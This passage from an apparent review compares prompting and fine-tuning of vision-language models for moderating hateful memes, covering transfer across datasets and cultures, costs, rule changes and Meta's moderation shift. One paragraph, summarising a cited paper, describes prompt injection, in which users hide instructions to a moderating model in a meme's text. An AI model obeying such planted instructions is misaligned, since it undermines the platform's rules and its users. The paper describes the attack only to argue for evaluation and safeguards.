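These justifications may not reveal how the models chose their labels, because the prompt asked for the label before the justification. The supposedly example-free prompt also included a sample answer, "non-hateful", which may have made the models less likely to flag memes. Some of Claude's misses may be unusable answers rather than misjudgements, because its reported precision and recall are consistent only if it gave no usable label for more than a quarter of the memes.

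Other error analyses find many failures of judgement. In *FBHM*, the models often flagged replies that defend a group, because these contain both hateful-sounding words and the group's name. They also missed attacks phrased as praise or academic argument. Pan and colleagues list six types of error, and only one involves missing or incorrect visual details. The others include applying the guidelines too strictly, picking the wrong target, and reaching a reasonable interpretation that the annotators didn't share. For instance, annotators labelled one meme harmful to Joe Biden, but the model took the LGBTQ+ community to be the target and called it harmless.

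Most of these models are small or several years old, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't say how often each kind of error occurred. Still, if judgement is the usual problem, it makes sense that written guidelines can help more than better descriptions of the picture.

### Shortcuts

A trained model can label a meme correctly without understanding it. One warning sign is a classifier that scores well with only the text or only the picture. On MemeCF's harm label, BERT had an AUROC of 81.3 from the text alone, and a classifier using CLIP's image features had 79.6 from the picture alone. The best prompted model, which had both the text and the picture, had 64.9.

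The text result is plausible in itself, since a word often makes a meme harmful. The image result is more surprising because, according to the annotations, only 21% of the harmful memes have any of the decisive evidence in the picture. CLIP's ability to read some of the words printed on a picture may partly explain the result.

Another possibility is that the classifier recognises which dataset a meme came from. About a third of the harm memes are from HarMeme, which is about COVID-19, and the rest are from GuardHarMem. If 35% of the HarMeme memes are harmful in MemeCF, as in the original dataset, the overall label counts imply that about 64% of the GuardHarMem memes are. A program that recognised only the source would then have an AUROC of 63, about the same as the prompted models. The real proportions may be quite different, since GPT-5.5 relabelled the memes and the paper doesn't give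 label counts by source.

*FBHM* was designed partly to expose shortcuts. When Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on Hateful Memes, its macro-F1 on that dataset rose from 68.3 to 74.1. The fine-tuned model scored only 45.5 on *FBHM*'s new memes, which they consider proof that it had learned shortcuts specific to Hateful Memes. But Qwen had scored 46.0 on the new memes without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have caused the low score.

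What Qwen learned from Hateful Memes did not help it on the new set. It may have learned shortcuts, or it may have learned a label convention that doesn't apply elsewhere. Both versions of the model did worse than random guessing. The original flagged about 71% of the hateful memes and 78% of the harmless ones, and the fine-tuned version flagged about 72% and 80% (calculated from accuracy and macro-F1). Many of the harmless memes mention a group in hostile-sounding language in order to defend it, so the original, prompted model also seems to rely on a crude shortcut.

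Bhaskar and colleagues then left Qwen's weights unchanged and trained a small adjustment to add to its internal representation at each layer. They trained it on 500 labelled memes made from 50 base memes, and macro-F1 rose from 46.0 to 72.8 on memes made from the other 450 base memes. An adjustment this small is unlikely to have added much knowledge about the world, so the model probably already represented most of what it needed. However, five of the 25 rhetorical devices are harmless by design, and the adjustment may just have taught the model to recognise memes that use them.

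### Benchmarks in the training data

Another bias would favour prompted models. Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI have been public for years, and developers train general models on large amounts of internet data. If that data included the test memes and their labels, a zero-shot score would partly measure memorisation. Even without the labels, the data might include comments that explain or condemn a meme. A fine-tuned version of the same model would have had the same exposure, but would benefit less from it on memes it had learned to classify anyway. Contamination would therefore tend to make the published gaps between the two approaches too small.

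Some evidence fits this suspicion. GPT-5-mini had a macro-F1 of 84.8 on MAMI and 73.6 on Hateful Memes, but only 50.2 on FBHM, which came out in 2026. However, FBHM is deliberately difficult, and the fine-tuned models did no better on it. Most of the frontier models did poorly on HarMeme even though it has been public since 2021, which is evidence against widespread memorisation, at least of labels.

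Researchers could test for memorised labels by asking a model to label a meme from its file number alone, since any accuracy above chance would have to come from memory. They could also have the same annotators label similar memes from before and after a model's training cutoff. None of these studies reports either test, so nobody knows how much contamination has raised the zero-shot scores, if at all.

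## New datasets, languages and cultures

A moderation system has to classify memes that didn't exist when it was trained. Nearly all the fine-tuned scores so far come from an easier test, on held-out memes from the same collection as the training examples. On memes from a different collection, fine-tuned models lose much of their advantage and sometimes do worse than before fine-tuning.

### From one dataset to another

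Shahroor and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on Hateful Memes alone, then tested it on all 38 label sets in MemeLens:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 55.1% | 0.482 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes only | 56.9% | 0.495 |
| Unified model | 74.0% | 0.620 |

They conclude that a model trained on one dataset over-specialises, learning that dataset's patterns at the expense of others. The scores support a milder conclusion, that training on Hateful Memes hardly helped elsewhere but on average did no harm. About a fifth of the average gain of 0.013 across the 38 sets probably comes from Hateful Memes itself, which is one of them.

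The experiment also changes both the dataset and the task. A model trained only to recognise hate had to grade humour and find metaphors, so its low average is weak evidence of how well it would recognise hate in a new dataset. The unified model had trained on examples from all 38 datasets, so its score of 0.620 doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar ones either.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports a more focused test, in which four classifiers were trained on PrideMM's hate label and tested on Hateful Memes. MemePIVOT did best with 61.1%, down from 76.9% on PrideMM. MemeCLIP fell from 75.1% to 57.8%, and HarMDetect from 73.5% to 54.6%. The fourth, ISSUES, scored 58.0% on Hateful Memes. Both datasets label hate, but they define it differently, and all of PrideMM's images are about one movement.

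Several prompted models have scored above 61.1% on Hateful Memes, but the comparison is fair only if the test sets match. The reported scores suggest that the balanced set was used. If only 37.5% of the memes were hateful, as in the unseen set, MemePIVOT's accuracy and F1 would mean it found 91% of the hateful memes and flagged 57% of the others. Those rates would normally give an AUROC of at least 67, but the reported figure is 62.9. The other three classifiers show the same mismatch, which disappears for all four if half the memes are hateful.

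*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probably used the balanced set too. It reports 63.2% for prompting Qwen2-VL-7B and 71.3% for prompting GPT-4o, so both models beat all four transferred classifiers without any training on hate labels. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B got only 57.6%. But the transferred classifiers are small systems built on CLIP, so their poor results don't show that a fine-tuned multimodal language model would transfer as badly.

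Mei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes in the ordinary way and tested it on HarMeme. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 55.2%, but AUROC only from 64.8 to 63.0. The fine-tuned model still ranked the memes almost as well as before, so most of the drop in accuracy came from a badly placed cut-off. On MAMI, fine-tuning on Hateful Memes raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered AUROC by 5.1 points.

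### Training on many datasets at once

One remedy is to give the model many label conventions to learn from. Shahroor and colleagues first made the label names consistent, merging, for example, "not_harmful" and "non-hateful" into one label. They then wrote one instruction for each dataset and had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro write ten paraphrases each. The instructions are in English, but the labels and explanations are in the language of the meme.

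The model first learned to write only the label, in three passes through the combined data, and then to write the label followed by an explanation, in six more passes. Since each dataset has its own instructions, the model can learn to apply a different convention depending on how the question is worded.

The unified model's average macro-F1 was 0.046 higher than that of separately fine-tuned models, but four of the 38 label sets account for about 60% of the gain: Islamophobic memes, types of misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, the intention behind English memes, and hate in Spanish. The separately fine-tuned models had done poorly on all four. The median gain across the 38 sets is only about 0.02 (calculated from the scores for each dataset).

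Some of the gain may also come from the training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was a tenth as large for the separate models as in the unified model's first stage. With a few hundred examples, 20 passes at that rate may not have been enough to train them fully.

The macro-F1 scores by language show where separate training stayed ahead:

| Language | Label sets | Separate models | Unified model |
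|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Bengali | 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| German | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| English | 20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 4 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Romanian | 2 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mixed Hindi and English | 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

These averages are recalculated from the individual datasets because the paper's language table repeats the image-only scores for Spanish and Romanian in the column for separate multimodal models.

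The lead in Hindi means very little. Both models classified 46 of the 61 test memes correctly, and their macro-F1 scores differ only because they made different kinds of mistakes. The lead in Arabic comes almost entirely from Prop2Hate-Meme, a dataset of Arabic memes labeled for hate. Separate training scored 0.65 there and the unified model 0.55, while always answering "not hateful" would score about 0.43. On ArMeme's propaganda labels, the two approaches scored within about 0.01 of each other.

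Separate training also worked much better than joint training for identifying the targets of HarMeme's COVID-19 memes, scoring 0.55 against 0.42. So training one model on several datasets can worsen results on a dataset with unusual labels, although results on most datasets improved a little or stayed about the same.

None of the work discussed here measures how the unified model handles a dataset beyond its original 38. Shahroor and colleagues could test this by leaving one dataset out of training at a time and evaluating the model on it.

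### Looking up labelled memes

Mei and colleagues tried another remedy, which lets a model use labelled memes from a new dataset without changing its weights. Their system, RA-HMD, starts with the joint fine-tuning described earlier. In the second stage, the language model is frozen, and a small network learns to turn the model's internal representation into a list of numbers used to find similar memes.

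For each training meme, the system looks up a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. The loss is

loss = −log [e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))]

where s₁ is the meme's similarity to the one with the same label and s₂ its similarity to the other. If s₁ is 0.8 and s₂ is 0.6, the loss is 0.60. Reducing s₂ to zero lowers it to 0.37. Training therefore pushes apart memes that look alike but have different labels, such as a hateful meme and its benign confounder. The loss on the classifier's answers also continues in this stage.

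At test time, the system retrieves the most similar labelled memes from a database and lets them vote:

score = σ(Σ yₖsₖ)

Here yₖ is 1 for a harmful neighbour and −1 for a harmless one, sₖ is its similarity to the new meme, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Two harmful neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one with 0.7 give a sum of 1.0 and a score of 0.73. Accuracy improved with more neighbours up to about 20.

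The same trained model can label a meme by this vote, by writing the label, or with its small classifier. Mei and colleagues compared the three methods using Qwen2-VL-7B, first on the dataset it had trained on and then on a different one. For the transfer tests, they trained on HarMeme to test on Hateful Memes, and the reverse. These are the accuracies:

| Method | Hateful Memes, same dataset | Hateful Memes, transfer | HarMeme, same dataset | HarMeme, transfer |
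|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 81.9% | 64.3% | 88.0% | 60.3% |
| Small classifier | 82.1% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 52.2% |
| Vote of similar memes | 81.8% | 69.3% | 88.0% | 81.7% |

The three methods score almost the same on familiar data, so an ordinary benchmark score can't be used to predict that one of them will fail elsewhere. After training on Hateful Memes, the first two did worse on HarMeme than a program that always answers "harmless", which scores about 65%.

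The vote has an important advantage, though, because it retrieves labelled memes from the training part of the *new* dataset. HarMeme's training part has about 3,000 memes, so a platform would avoid the retraining but not the labelling. The labelled memes also seem to account for most of the vote's accuracy. When Mei and colleagues skipped the first stage and left the language model as it was, the vote still classified 78.1% of HarMeme correctly. Skipping that stage reduced accuracy more on Hateful Memes, from 69.3% to 62.1%.

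The table below compares the vote with other approaches across all six datasets in the study. The first two columns are for models trained on one dataset and tested on another, and the last is for RA-HMD trained and tested on the same dataset. All but GPT-4o use Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning, four examples in the prompt | Vote | GPT-4o, prompted | RA-HMD, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
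| Hateful Memes | 60.6% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 82.1% |
| HarMeme | 62.4% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 88.1% |
| MAMI | 66.0% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| Harm-P | 56.4% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 91.6% |
| MultiOFF | 62.0% | 63.8% | 58.3% | 71.1% |
| PrideMM | 55.4% | 69.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |

The vote makes much better use of labelled examples than a prompt containing four of them, although it has many more to choose from. The vote and GPT-4o each win on three datasets when GPT-4o's prompts are optimised for each dataset. Mei and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the vote beat GPT-4o by 11.3 points on PrideMM, but with the better prompts GPT-4o leads by 6 points.

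Harm-P is again an outlier. The vote scored 27 points below a model trained on the dataset, even with thousands of its labelled memes available. Harm-P memes that a model trained elsewhere treats as similar often have different labels.

### The same memes in five countries

Datasets differ in topics, rules and annotators, so a failure to transfer between them could have several causes. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) isolates the effect of annotators' backgrounds better. It contains 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, with labels from people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China.

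American annotators labelled about 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese annotators about 63%. American and Indian annotators agreed on 67% of the memes. Since the American labels split almost evenly, unrelated labels would match them about half the time, so 67% is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

People within a country also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States. Some of the difference between countries may therefore be ordinary disagreement about hard cases. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) checked for this in text posts by comparing agreement between countries with agreement between randomly chosen groups of annotators. Closely related countries agreed well by this standard, but culturally distant ones agreed significantly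 less than the random groups did, which suggests that culture has an effect of its own.

When Bui and colleagues prompted multimodal models without examples, the models' labels matched the American annotators' best. Shahroor and colleagues quote the highest accuracy for each country, shown here beside their own fine-tuned models:

| Annotators | Best prompted model | Qwen, fine-tuned on 209 memes | Unified model |
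|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.8% | 77% | 74.1% |
| Germany | 72.2% | 72% | 75.4% |
| Mexico | 69.2% | 62% | 80.0% |
| China | 68.7% | 64% | 77.0% |
| India | 63.1% | 75% | 75.4% |

The prompted models' advantage on American labels is larger than it appears from the first column, because always answering "hateful" would be right about 51% of the time by the American labels and 63% by the Chinese ones. The best prompted score is about 25 points above that baseline for the United States but only about 6 for China. For India, copying the American annotators' labels would score 67%, higher than the best prompted model.

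Fine-tuning on local labels seems to help most with Indian memes, where prompting was weakest. But the fine-tuned models' test sets have only 61 memes each, so every score in the last two columns has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Fine-tuning on 209 memes also did worse than prompting for Mexico and China.

The unified model's lead in these two countries may come from what it learned about hate from the other datasets. It may also have trained on translations of its own test memes, which could have inflated its scores, unless Shahroor and colleagues kept all five versions of each meme together when they divided the data.

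A prompted model's default standard for harm is closest to American judgements, while a fine-tuned model learns the standard of the people who labelled its training data. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) evaluates vision-language models on hateful memes across cultures and languages.

### References that models don't know

A model could also mislabel a foreign meme because it doesn't recognise what the meme refers to. In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to explain 768 Chinese and 485 English memes, many about anime, comics and games. One model correctly described a picture of an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette, but took the meme to be about political scheming. It didn't recognise the official as Zhuge Liang, a statesman famous for mourning his rival Zhou Yu, so it missed the joke that his grief was an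 act.

Each explanation has to satisfy a checklist with about 12 items on average. The items cover what is visible, who or what the meme refers to, the background knowledge needed, and how these produce the meaning. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, grade every item, and an explanation succeeds only if both pass all of its items. These are some of the results:

| Model | Full success | Visible content | Background knowledge |
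|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 92.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 72.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3% | 74.7% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 3.3% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also turned the human-written explanations into checklists, which may favour it, although ranking the models by either grader alone gives nearly the same order. The standard is strict, so the small Qwen, which scored 3.3%, may have partly understood some of the other memes. But it seldom had the background knowledge that these memes require, and it is the model that Shahroor and colleagues fine-tuned.

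All 26 models covered visible content better than background knowledge. For the typical model, 13% of explanations identified the right character or work but lacked the necessary background. Only about 2% had both and still missed the meaning. In the error analyses of hateful memes discussed earlier, models more often had the facts and misjudged them. The difference is probably due to the memes, since Wang and colleagues chose ones that depend on obscure references.

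Gemini's success rate was 76.7% on the English memes and 49.9% on the Chinese ones. Its score for visible content was only 5 points lower in Chinese, while its score for background knowledge was 22 points lower. However, the two sets also come from different websites, and anime, comics and games make up 59% of the Chinese memes but 36% of the English ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge. Their system has the model guess which characters or works appear in the meme, checks the guesses against a database of cultural references, and uses the matches to search the web. The model then explains the meme again using the search results. This raised the success rate of the four models they tested in detail by 3.6 to 7.4 points, more than an ordinary web search did.

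The extra text also made some responses worse. Gemini corrected 26.5% of its failed explanations but failed on 11.5% of those it had previously gotten right, and all four models described the picture less completely than before. The benchmark has no labels for hate or harm, so it's unclear how often better background knowledge would change a moderation decision.

### Four Indian languages

HASOC-Meme 2025, a public contest on memes in Bengali, Bodo, Gujarati and Hindi, provides a direct comparison of prompting and training in languages other than English. Bodo is a language of northeastern India with few digital resources. Systems had to label each meme for sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity and abuse.

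Hassan, Migaev and colleagues, in *Bridging Modalities for Hate Speech Detection in Memes*, describe the entry that came first in three of the four languages. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash with no examples, then with ten labelled ones: the five training memes with the most similar words and the five with the most similar picture descriptions. They also trained small text classifiers on the words in each meme, an English translation and a written description of the picture. The macro-F1 scores, out of 100, were:

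| Approach | Bengali | Bodo | Gujarati | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training memes available | 2,693 | 378 | 889 | 1,141 |
| Gemini, no examples | 59.5 | 46.3 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Gemini, ten examples | 54.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Text classifiers, trained on all four languages | 59.9 | 54.5 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Text classifiers, trained on Bodo only | – | 57.4 | – | – |
| Combined system | 62.8 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

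Fine-tuning on a few hundred memes beat prompting by 11 points in Bodo, but the two scored almost the same in Bengali, which had the most training data. In Hassan and colleagues' results for Bengali, prompting beat only one fine-tuned model, a classifier that combined image and text encoders, although they write that it outperformed their fine-tuned models.

The ten examples helped in Bodo and hurt in Bengali. Examples may help more in a language that is unfamiliar to the model, but Bodo's test set has only 254 memes, so the difference could also be due to chance.

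Bodo is also an exception to the benefits of shared training. The classifiers scored nearly three points higher when trained on Bodo alone than when trained on all four languages. Hassan and colleagues suspect that annotators applied the labels inconsistently in Bodo. If so, the classifiers may have learned rules from the examples in other languages that the Bodo annotators didn't follow.

The combined system used whichever method had done best on validation data for each language and label. In Hindi, for example, prompting could handle one label and a trained classifier another. The combined system beat the best single approach in every language, by 0.8 points in Hindi and 4.8 in Bodo. Some of that gain may come from the cut-offs, which the researchers adjusted so that each trained classifier gave a label about as often as the annotators had.

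## Cost, changing rules and explanations in use

A platform choosing between prompting and fine-tuning has to consider accuracy, the cost of checking each post, changes to its rules, and users who want to know why it removed their posts.

### The cost of a million memes

AI companies usually charge for a prompted model by the token, and more for output tokens than for input tokens. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports both token counts for the four frontier models it tested on HarMeme's 354 test memes. The paper gives no prices, so the last column assumes $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for every model.

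| Model | Tokens read per meme | Tokens written per meme | Cost of a million memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 237 | 34 | $800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 196 | 115 | $1,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 974 | 409 | $6,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 224 | 845 | $8,900 |

Real prices differ between companies, so the ranking could change. The prompt asked for a single digit, so nearly everything the models wrote was presumably reasoning. More reasoning didn't produce better labels. Claude wrote the least and had the highest accuracy, while Kimi wrote the most and had the lowest.

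*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports the actual cost of testing models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images. One run cost $26 to $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $17 to $63 with GPT-5.6, depending on how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt included. That is $6,500 to $12,250 per million posts for Gemini and $4,250 to $15,750 for GPT. Running Gemini with the full policy on all 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected over about ten months would have cost around $14 million, if those posts resembled the test posts.

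An open model avoids these fees but needs hardware. In the same study, Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, processed about 49 posts with images per minute. At that speed, keeping up with Bluesky would take about 50 copies running continuously.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports no running cost for MemePIVOT, its own small classifier, which was trained on an Nvidia T4, a modest graphics card. If the whole system, including the software that finds the printed text, handles ten memes a second on a T4 rented for 50 cents an hour, a million memes take about 28 hours and cost about $14. Even if this guess is ten times too low, the classifier is far cheaper than any of the prompted models.

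The paper, which promotes a cheaper alternative, concludes that frontier models are too expensive for moderation at internet scale. This conclusion depends on what the model would replace. Checking every post on a big platform with a large model would be very expensive. But if a person takes 30 seconds per post and earns $15 an hour, human review of a million posts costs $125,000, about ten times as much as Gemini with the full policy.

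### The cost of the labels

Fine-tuning has a set-up cost that prompting mostly avoids. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* lists twelve earlier meme collections, seven of which have between 3,500 and 7,500 memes. At a minute per judgement, giving every PrideMM image its five labels would take about 420 hours, or $6,300 at $15 an hour. The labels would cost as much as prompting Gemini on half a million posts, so a busy platform would soon recover the money. This estimate leaves out finding the memes and paying engineers, which could easily cost more than the labelling.

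Harmful examples for training are hard to find. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts unsafe, so collecting 1,000 unsafe posts at random would mean labelling about 37,000. When they instead searched for posts similar to those Bluesky had already flagged, 35% of the results were unsafe. But a classifier trained on such a collection gets mostly examples of the kinds of harm that the old system already detected.

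Prompting also needs labels to measure how well the prompt works, and even a large test can contain few harmful posts. On the random posts, Majumdar and colleagues report an F1 of 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. These scores are consistent with a test containing only 24 unsafe posts, where Gemini found 16 and raised 13 false alarms, while Bluesky's system found 3 and raised none. The difference in recall is large enough to be convincing, but one more or one fewer correct answer would noticeably change either F1 score.

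### When the rules change

When the rules change, editing a prompt takes minutes, while updating a fine-tuned model takes new labels and another round of training. However, there is fairly little evidence on whether the edited prompt changes the right decisions.

Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy the models received. The shortest prompt had only the label definitions, 242 words in all. Others added the principles behind the policy, the detailed rules and exceptions, or both. The models did respond to the detailed rules, which roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

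The study also found that 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same whichever prompt it received. Most posts are harmless under any rules, so agreement can be this high even if the policy has a large effect on which posts are flagged. If a model flags 8% of posts with one prompt and only half of those with another, 96% of its decisions are unchanged.

Specialised training can make a model harder to adapt to new rules. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to recognise a fixed list of harms in conversations with AI systems, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. It evidently kept using the categories it was trained on instead of those in the policy, which is a drawback for a platform that often revises its rules.

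All of these prompts described the same policy in more or less detail. A stricter test would change a rule, then check whether the affected posts get new labels and the others keep their old ones. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that allows this. Researchers at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, graded from safe to high-risk. A policy change gave 10,000 of them a different label, so a classifier that had learned the old labels perfectly would be right about only 80% of the posts afterwards.

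Their own system stores the policy as a library of past decisions. A trained model called NoteCap first turns each new post into a short structured description that keeps six to eight suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases among 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, and a post that matches no case closely enough goes to a person.

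If nine cases qualify, five labelled low-risk and four safe, the system labels the post low-risk by majority vote. If moderators then relabel two of the five as safe under a new policy, the vote becomes six to three for safe, and the system classifies similar posts differently without any training.

Lu and colleagues report that this beat prompting, fine-tuning and other retrieval systems both before and after the policy change, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% at the best risk levels. They call the method training-free, but only the updates require no training. NoteCap itself was trained on 100,000 annotated posts, and somebody still has to find and relabel the affected cases. Relabelling would not help if a new rule depended on a detail that NoteCap leaves out of its descriptions.

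*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises a different objection to relying on prompts. The model is supposed to follow a platform's rules only where they agree with higher-level instructions, such as those set by the model's maker, which the platform can't fully see or control. Users can also hide instructions to the model in a post, an attack known as prompt injection. Memes seem an easy place to do this because the model has to read the text on them. The paper concludes that prompts need thorough evaluation and other safeguards.

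### What a justification is worth

A written justification may not describe how the model reached its label, as the earlier examples of right labels with wrong reasons suggest. It can still be useful if it points to something a moderator can check.

One meme in MemeCF contains the words "shame on you fork tongued devils". The annotation, which GPT-5.5 drafted, explains that "fork tongued" refers to a stereotype about Native Americans. A moderator who doesn't know the stereotype might pass the meme as a generic insult, but can look the phrase up in a minute. That check works whether or not the stereotype actually led GPT-5.5 to the label.

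A justification can also show that the model is applying a poor standard. GPT-5.5 labelled another meme harmful because someone had edited Donald Trump's eyes to be blank and white, which it described as dehumanising. Many moderators would immediately reject that reason, but they wouldn't see it if the model gave only the label. However, a tired reviewer may accept a fluent argument without looking at the meme.

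Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported each decision. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma left 50% of the 177 rules uncited and Qwen3.5 left 48%, though many of those rules may not have applied. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. A policy team could use such disagreements to find rules that need clearer wording.

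A model may cite a rule that didn't affect its decision. One could test this by deleting the rule from the prompt and running the model again. If the label stays the same, the rule wasn't needed to produce it.

In Lu and colleagues' system, the retrieved cases determine the label directly, so a moderator can see which past decisions produced it. This is a more reliable record than a written argument, but it doesn't show why the system considered two posts similar. The reasons stored with each case also concern the old post and may not apply to the new one.

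### Combining the two

Since small classifiers are cheap and large models can follow new instructions, an obvious design is to run the classifier on every post and send only the uncertain ones to the large model. By the estimates above, running the classifier on a million memes costs $14. Sending a tenth of them to the large model adds about $1,200, compared with $12,000 for sending them all.

This saving limits how many harmful memes the system can find. If the classifier confidently clears 5% of them, those memes never reach the large model, and the system can find at most 95% however good the large model is. The design therefore needs a classifier whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. MemePIVOT produces an uncertainty score, but its paper warns that the model can still be overconfident about new meme formats and unfamiliar references, where a second opinion would help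 most.

The large model also has to be better on the memes it receives. On HarMeme, MemePIVOT was more accurate overall than all four frontier models, so passing its uncertain cases to one of them could lower accuracy. Measured gains from combining the two approaches are modest. Hassan and colleagues' combined system gained less than five points in every language.

Another option is to pay for the large model once, to label training data for a small one, much as GPT-5.5 did for MemeCF. MemePIVOT learned to predict those labels far better for harm than for hate. The small model also learns the large model's standard for what counts as harmful, so a classifier that copied GPT-5.5 perfectly on HarMeme would miss every harmful meme that GPT-5.5 missed.

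Large models can also save reviewers' time without removing any posts from the platform. Meta has used language models to take posts out of the human review queue when it is confident that they break no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A mistake here leaves a bad post online but doesn't take down anyone's legitimate post.

### Meta's move to language models

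Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors for moderation. The company said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. People still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

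By the autumn, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

In November, several Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that break no rules (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations.

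Both accounts could be true, because 13% is an average. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. If the AI gets 8% wrong in the languages that make up 90% of posts and 15% wrong in the rest, its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower. Speakers of the less common languages would see 50% more mistakes than before. Meta's statement includes no figures by language or type of rule, and the employees' accounts include no error rates.

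Meta's regular statistics don't resolve this either. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes each quarter. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, and it covers 2025, before most of the change.

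Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published in March, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October that the Board has early, confidential access to the new system and will use that access to write guidance for the industry.

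It is unclear from public reports whether Meta prompts or fine-tunes its models. Meta had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. This sounds like fine-tuning, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also describes people training the AI. But news reports and companies use "training" loosely, and it could also mean writing prompts or choosing examples for them. Meta may well use prompting for some rules and fine-tuning for others.
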